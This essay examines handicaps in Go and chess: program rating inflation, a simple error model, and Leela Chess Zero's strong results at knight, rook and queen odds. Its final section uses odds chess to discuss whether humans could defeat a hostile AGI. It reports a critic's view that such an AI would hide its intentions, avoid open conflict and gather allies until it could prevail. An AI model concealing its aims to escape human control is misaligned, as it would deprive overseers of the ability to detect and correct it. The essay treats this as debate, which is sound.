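Real programs vary their play, which limits the effect. The KataGo project warns that its ratings may be "mildly inflated" because its networks play only each other. A participant in lightvector's *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* quotes a rating of about 13,227 for one of these networks. No professional has a rating on that scale, so nobody can convert the figure into handicap stones against a human.

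Rating unrelated programs together causes a different problem. After someone recalculated the ratings on a server where Go programs play each other, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data" (*CGOS source on github*, 2021). He considered replacing the single rating with several numbers per program.

For AlphaGo Master, inflation could have raised the estimated value of a stone considerably. A lead of 1,119 points means an expected score of 99.8%, which is hard to measure directly. If the true lead were 800 points, a stone without komi would be worth 320 points instead of 448. Inflation could also affect the handicap games, because a version that can exploit its opponent's weaknesses can still do so when giving three stones. The two errors would then partly cancel.

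### Joining the programs to the human scale

Ten games against Fan Hui link AlphaGo's ratings to human ratings. AlphaGo, running on many machines, won eight of them. That score is equivalent to a lead of 241 points, close to the 232 points by which its rating of 3,140 exceeds his. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against professionals, and a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite lead, so its rating of 4,858 comes from games between programs.

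*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how weak such links can be. It estimates KataGo's strength on a rating list of professionals, on the assumption that rating gaps between strong programs add up:

- It assumes that an early KataGo network examining 80,000 positions per move equals ELF, another program, at 4,395 or more.
- Reducing the search to 1,600 positions takes off about 834 points.
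- A newer network without any search won only 27 of 3,200 games against that version, which takes off another 823.

This leaves the newer network with a rating of about 2,738 without search. As a check, the paper compares it with AlphaGo Zero's network, rated 3,055 without search. The 317-point difference is small for such a long calculation, but it is worth most of a stone at KataGo's level.

At the lower end, KGS ranks provide a better link between program ratings and human ranks. In the 2016 tournament, Crazy Stone was rated 631 points above Pachi. The two had reached 6 dan and 2 dan on KGS, so one rank spanned about 158 points, which is between the widths of a human rank at 1 dan and at 7 dan under the European formula. The versions on KGS may have differed from those in the tournament, but there is no sign that this part of the program scale is badly stretched relative to the human scale.

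At higher ratings, only the European formula is available for comparison. A free move is worth 430 points to KataGo, and the formula makes a rank that wide at a rating slightly above 3,000, where gennan places a world champion. KataGo is stronger than that in normal matches, so the formula would predict a higher value for it. The short searches in KataGo's training games may explain the difference, or the formula may rise too steeply beyond the level of the players whose games it fits.

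## How much handicap a far stronger player can overcome

Komodo started without a knight against a copy of itself and lost 998 of 1,000 games. Leela Chess Zero now gives grandmasters the same handicap in fast games and usually wins. Grandmasters, unlike the copy of Komodo, make enough mistakes to lose the advantage of the extra knight. A simple model of errors shows how large a handicap a strong player can overcome and when further improvement stops helping.

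### A model of errors

Suppose a handicap is worth m pawns at the start of the game. Both players then make errors, each of which costs the difference between the move played and the best move available. Over a whole game, the odds giver loses an average of e_G pawns in this way and the odds receiver loses e_R. The receiver's average lead is then

lead = m + e_G − e_R

The game is even when the receiver's errors add up to m pawns more than the giver's (e_R − e_G = m). In Go, the lead would be the final margin in points, but chess has no final margin, so the lead only represents how far the balance has moved.

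Individual games scatter around this average, and the spread s measures how widely. On the usual logistic curve,

receiver's expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/s))

Between equal players, the errors cancel and the lead is m. If 1/s replaces the slope of the human conversion curves, the handicap's rating value is 173.7 × m/s, which grows as s falls.

Players who make large errors have erratic results, so s should fall as they improve. The examples below set s at a quarter of the total pawns the two players lose. That rule and all the error figures are invented, and the handicap is always three pawns, roughly a knight.

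### Who gets better

If both players improve equally, the handicap becomes more decisive:

| Pawns lost by each player | Spread | Receiver's score | Rating value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 62% | 87 |
| 6 | 3 | 73% | 174 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 88% | 347 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 1,042 |

The same happens when the players are unequal. Suppose the giver loses six pawns per game through errors and the receiver nine. This three-pawn difference equals the handicap, so the game is even. Without the handicap, the giver would score 69%, a lead of 139 rating points. If both players halve their errors, the giver still scores 69% without the handicap, so the rating gap is unchanged. But their errors now differ by only one and a half pawns, half of what the giver needs to offset the handicap, so the receiver scores 69% when the handicap is given.

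If only the giver improves, the handicap becomes easier to overcome. In this table, the receiver always loses nine pawns:

| Pawns lost by the giver | Giver's rating lead | Rating value of the handicap | Giver's score with the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 139 | 139 | 50% |
| 3 | 347 | 174 | 73% |
| 0 | 695 | 232 | 94% |

As the giver improves, the handicap's rating value still rises because the games become less erratic, but the giver's rating lead rises faster. This improvement is limited because the giver cannot make fewer than zero errors. Even a perfect giver cannot, on average, overcome a handicap of m pawns against a receiver whose errors lose less than m pawns per game. If the receiver loses only two pawns per game, a giver who makes no errors scores 12%.

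The giver scores much worse when only the receiver improves. A giver who loses one pawn per game scores 82% against a receiver who loses seven, 50% against one who loses four and 6% against one who loses two. Giving a human extra time has much the same effect when they receive odds from an engine.

The model treats e_R as a fixed property of the receiver. In practice, it also depends on the opponent, because some opponents create positions that are much harder to play. This matters a great deal for Leela's results.

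### Perfect play and the draw

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. If the position is still a draw after the handicap, two perfect players will draw every game, and the handicap is worth no rating points. If the handicap makes the position lost for the player who gives it, the other player will win every game, and no finite number of rating points equals the handicap.

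Kaufman's evaluations from 2024 include a likely example of each. He puts White's f-pawn, on f2, at 0.71 and pawn and move at 1.20. If these figures use the current engine scale, where +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, the first handicap probably leaves a draw and the second probably loses. Leela's formula for wins, draws and losses shows what should happen as play becomes more accurate and its own spread parameter falls:

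| Spread in Leela's formula | f2 pawn: receiver wins | f2 pawn: rating value | Pawn and move: receiver wins | Pawn and move: rating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 98 | 55% | 168 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 118 | 60% | 234 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 84 | 69% | 294 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18 | 88% | 479 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 1 | 98% | 817 |

A difference of half a pawn in evaluation separates a handicap that stops mattering as players get stronger from one that comes to decide every game. Weak players would hardly notice that difference.

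Nobody has proved either result. An evaluation is an engine's estimate, and engines can be badly wrong about positions where extra material does not help. A reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes a position that Stockfish 14 evaluates at 15 pawns in Black's favour, although White can draw just by moving the king. In *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an engine recommends a line that wins two pawns but ends in a fortress, a defensive position the other side cannot break. The post adds that Leela does no better on such positions.

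A value of 0.71 also fits Kaufman's own matches poorly. When Komodo played itself without the f2 pawn in 2017, the side with the extra pawn won at least 81% of the games, far more than the formula can give at any spread. Either Komodo defended badly by current standards or the handicap is closer to losing than a value of 0.71 would mean. Repeating the match with a current engine would help show which is right. If the game is still a theoretical draw without the f2 pawn, the handicap's rating value should by now have begun to fall from 390 points.

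### From the low 1900s to 2,600

The rating at which humans break even against an engine that gives them a knight has risen considerably. Around 2017, lkaufman wrote that Komodo had performed "somewhere in the lower 1900s FIDE" over two years at knight odds. In December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project put the break-even rating at about 2,600 FIDE for a knight and about 2,400 for a rook.

Both knight figures are rough. Kaufman called the error margins of Komodo's handicap matches huge. The classical event in Jerusalem included only two games at knight odds. Leela won both, and Kaufman took them as confirming an estimate he already held. At rook odds, Leela's performance was 2,417 against the titled players, compared with 2,321 overall. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela plays as if its opponents were good enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw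 by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones refuse.

The different time limits make the rise look smaller than it was. Komodo's opponents usually had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, while the 2025 estimate is for 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. Kaufman adds about 100 points to Leela's break-even rating for games of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds, which would bring it to 2,700, about 800 points above Komodo's. In Jerusalem, Leela also had to play up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

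Better chess in general cannot explain a rise this large. If Komodo was rated 3,400 and broke even against players rated 1,925, the 1/rating pattern in Kaufman's table implies that an engine of the same type would need a rating of about 6,300 to break even against players rated 2,600. Kaufman assigns perfect play a rating of only 4,000.

Two matches at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move give a more direct comparison. In April 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at the same odds in which another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, won two games against Leela, drew two and lost 14. Komodo scored 17% and Leela 83%. If the two grandmasters were about equally strong, Leela was about 560 rating points stronger than Komodo at knight odds, with a standard error of more than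 200.

Much of the improvement comes from training for odds games. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project used a normal network with contempt turned on for about the first year. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds. The next table compares Leela's estimated Lichess performance in early 2024, from Leela Chess Zero, with Kaufman's break-even estimates of March 2025, quoted in a reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Leela plays White in the rook and queen rows.

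| Handicap | Early 2024, rapid | March 2025, five minutes plus three seconds | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2,800 | 3,200 | 400 |
| Rook | 2,650 | 3,050 | 400 |
| Queen | 1,800 | 2,550 | 750 |

Perhaps 200 points of each rise come from the shorter games, since Leela's knight-odds performance in 2024 was already 200 points higher in blitz than in rapid. That leaves a gain of about 200 points each for knight and rook odds, and 550 for queen odds. The developers also improved the search during this period, so the new networks do not explain all of the remaining gain.

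Kaufman underestimated the progress. Replying to Restrepo (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, he expected the engine's play at queen odds to reach about 2,000 FIDE in three-minute games, and perhaps 100 points more with a dedicated network. He thought further improvement would not be easy. Less than five months later, he thought that an International Master rated 2,400 would win a five-minute match at queen odds, but that a FIDE Master rated 2,300 would lose one.

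Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match to the chess engine Leela 14–2 at knight odds. At rook odds he lost 9½–4½, although he also had the first move in eight of the 14 games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. By the Elo formula, Leela's rating lead fell from 338 points to 130, but the matches were short and Leela had better hardware in the rook-odds match.

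In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a $300 prize for beating the engine at queen-for-knight odds. To qualify, a titled player with a blitz rating over 2,500 had to finish 30 consecutive games with more wins than losses.

### Making the receiver go wrong

An ordinary engine searches for the move that is best against the strongest reply. When it is a piece down, this often means exchanging pieces and losing slowly. A human who is trying to beat a weaker player avoids exchanges, complicates the position and waits for mistakes.

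In the model, a bad move can be worth playing if it increases e_R more than e_G. Suppose a retreat worsens the giver's position by half a pawn but leads to positions in which the receiver loses an extra pawn on average. The giver then gains half a pawn on average, although an engine would mark the retreat as an error and a perfect opponent would win faster because of it.

In examples on Lichess, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this objectively worsens its position, and chooses pawn structures that humans rarely see. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler thinks that finding the best moves is much less important in odds chess than keeping up the tension, and that the player giving odds often has to sacrifice further pawns to create winning chances.

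In the Jerusalem games, nobody who beat Leela at rook odds had a Lichess accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Lichess calculates this percentage from an engine's evaluation of a player's moves. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won through further small errors. The losing players overlooked tactics that masters can usually find with enough time, but they rarely made obvious blunders.

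Contempt alone gives an engine some of this ability, but it doesn't prepare the engine for unfamiliar positions. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that a normal network with contempt got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. It did especially badly without a bishop, when it neglected weak pawns as if the bishop were still there. The odds network was better both at exploiting human errors and at playing with missing pieces, so the results cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

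The strongest odds network was trained for knight odds, but Kaufman found that it also played better at rook and queen odds, so it had apparently learned something about odds chess in general. KataGo's developer describes a different method in a reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. In some training games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where its opponent is likely to go wrong, while the other learns to keep the position simple. Because the same network plays both sides, it soon learns to counter any trick that works too well. The method should teach general ways of exploiting a search advantage, but not the particular mistakes that people make.

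### A ceiling for perfect players

If 4,000 is the rating of perfect play, Kaufman's table also implies a limit on who can lose with an extra knight. Extending his knight value to that rating gives

1/R = 1/4,000 + 0.0001109 = 0.0003609

so R is about 2,770. A player rated above that on Chess.com should beat a perfect player who gives a knight. In terms of the model, a player rated 2,770 loses about a knight's worth of errors per game against a perfect opponent. The same arithmetic gives a limit of about 2,510 for a rook and 1,700 for a queen.

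Leela seems to have passed some of these limits already. Its break-even ratings in classical chess are 2,600 FIDE for a knight and 2,400 for a rook, or 2,800 and 2,600 on Chess.com if ratings there are 200 points higher at that level. The excess is small for a knight and depends on this rough conversion, but for a queen it is too large for the conversion to explain. Leela's break-even rating for a queen in blitz is 2,550 on Lichess, where ratings above 2,000 are fairly similar to Chess.com's, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. That is 850 points above the limit, or 650 after subtracting Kaufman's 200 points for faster games.

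Perfect play may deserve a rating above 4,000, but its definition is also a problem. A perfect player never worsens the result obtainable from the position. In a lost position, no move can worsen the result, so a perfect player could give away the remaining pieces without making an error. Perfect play therefore doesn't determine how often a player will win after giving a human a queen. That depends on choosing the losing moves that the opponent is most likely to answer badly.

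Something similar may be true in Go. Gennan estimated that a perfect player could give a world champion three or four stones. According to a reply to *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, KataGo on an ordinary home computer already breaks even when giving the world's best players that many. This report comes from one person's experience rather than a published series of matches. If it is accurate, either KataGo is close to perfect or human errors against a strong handicap player are larger than the European ratings suggest.

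### Handicap games and the risks of AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use odds chess to ask whether greater resources can protect people from a more intelligent opponent. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought the details hardly mattered because the weaker side could not expect to win. titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can win if the handicap is large enough.

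titotal, whose online ratings convert to about 1,100 FIDE, tested this against Stockfish 14. With an extra queen he won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops he won two of four. With an extra rook he lost about 20 games before his first draw and played another 30 before his first win. By the time he could use the rook, Stockfish had usually won back much of the material.

His method at queen odds was to avoid risks and exchange pieces. At the start he had 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After exchanging all the bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps. He concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. He argues that if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might still depend on them for electricity and servers while it faced the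 world's armies. A less intelligent AI under human control could also help defeat it.

The argument is strongest as a claim that some such limit exists, and even Leela has one. In a reply to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The beginner needed about ten games to do it.

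titotal's experiment is much weaker as an estimate of where the limit lies. Using it that way assumes that the weaker player's errors stay below the value of the handicap, which was true against Stockfish because it does not try to increase them. Adding 200 points to titotal's FIDE rating gives about 1,300 on Chess.com's scale. By Kaufman's table, a human rated about 2,300 could give that player a queen and break even. Yet Stockfish, with a nominal rating of 3,549, lost 90% of the games. Slow play and the different rating scales may explain part of this, but Stockfish was clearly poor at giving odds.

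Several replies to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* made this objection before Leela's queen-odds network existed. lc and gwern discussed training an engine to exploit weaker players, and others pointed out that human masters already do this. Nakamura had sacrificed his queen early in every game of a series on Chess.com and still reached a rating of about 2,500. That is easier than starting without a queen, because he usually got something in return. A later review of the post concluded that Leela's success had "severely undermined" its main result.

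Leela's games can also support the reverse argument. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing the engine as a way to question the common belief that structural advantages usually defeat intelligence. Its author downloaded Leela's games and sorted them by handicap, time limit and human rating. The author compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired, because the engine does not seem invincible but the human keeps blundering. An observer who saw only the starting position would expect the human to win because of the extra pieces.

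The data probably exaggerate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while those who are losing keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, and some resign early because the games are unrated. On the other hand, Leela could improve by searching more deeply or studying each opponent's past games. The argument depends on the assumption that a stronger opponent will find or create enough errors to cancel almost any advantage.

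Some of titotal's critics extend that assumption beyond chess. One compares a human in the real world to a four-year-old playing their third game of chess. Tic-tac-toe is so small that anyone can learn to draw against any opponent. Chess is larger, and the real world offers far more possible actions than either. If people's mistakes in the real world are correspondingly large, e_R could exceed any plausible m.

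Another reply is that real events are also much less predictable. A far more intelligent forecaster may be no better than a meteorologist at predicting the weather on a single day a year from now. In the model, this means a large s, so better decisions would improve results over many contests but might not decide a single one. Neither reply includes a way to measure e_R or s outside a game. titotal accepts that his results provide very little evidence about how much of an advantage people would need against a real AGI.

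A fixed exchange rate between pieces and rating points can mislead in the same way. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* counts a pawn as 200 Elo points and concludes that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero would fall from about 3,500 to 1,500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then beat it in almost every game. But in March 2025, the break-even rating against Leela at queen odds in blitz was between 2,300 and 2,400, so the same grandmaster would score only about 70% against it. The estimate of 1,500 may be nearly right for slow chess, since Kaufman's forecast of 2,000 for three-minute games corresponded to only about 1,500 at classical time limits. Leela's developers use a much smaller exchange rate for their bot, about 70 Elo points per point of material. At larger handicaps, the opponents are weaker and give back more of the material.

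Odds chess also fixes the handicap before the first move. One of titotal's critics argues that an AI with few resources would avoid open conflict, hide its intentions and look for allies until the balance had changed. titotal's example therefore depends on people discovering the AI early. He could also lose about 50 times at rook odds and try again, which a real conflict might not allow. A much stronger player, with a blitz rating of about 2,470, needed about 70 games against Leela to score more than half at queen odds.
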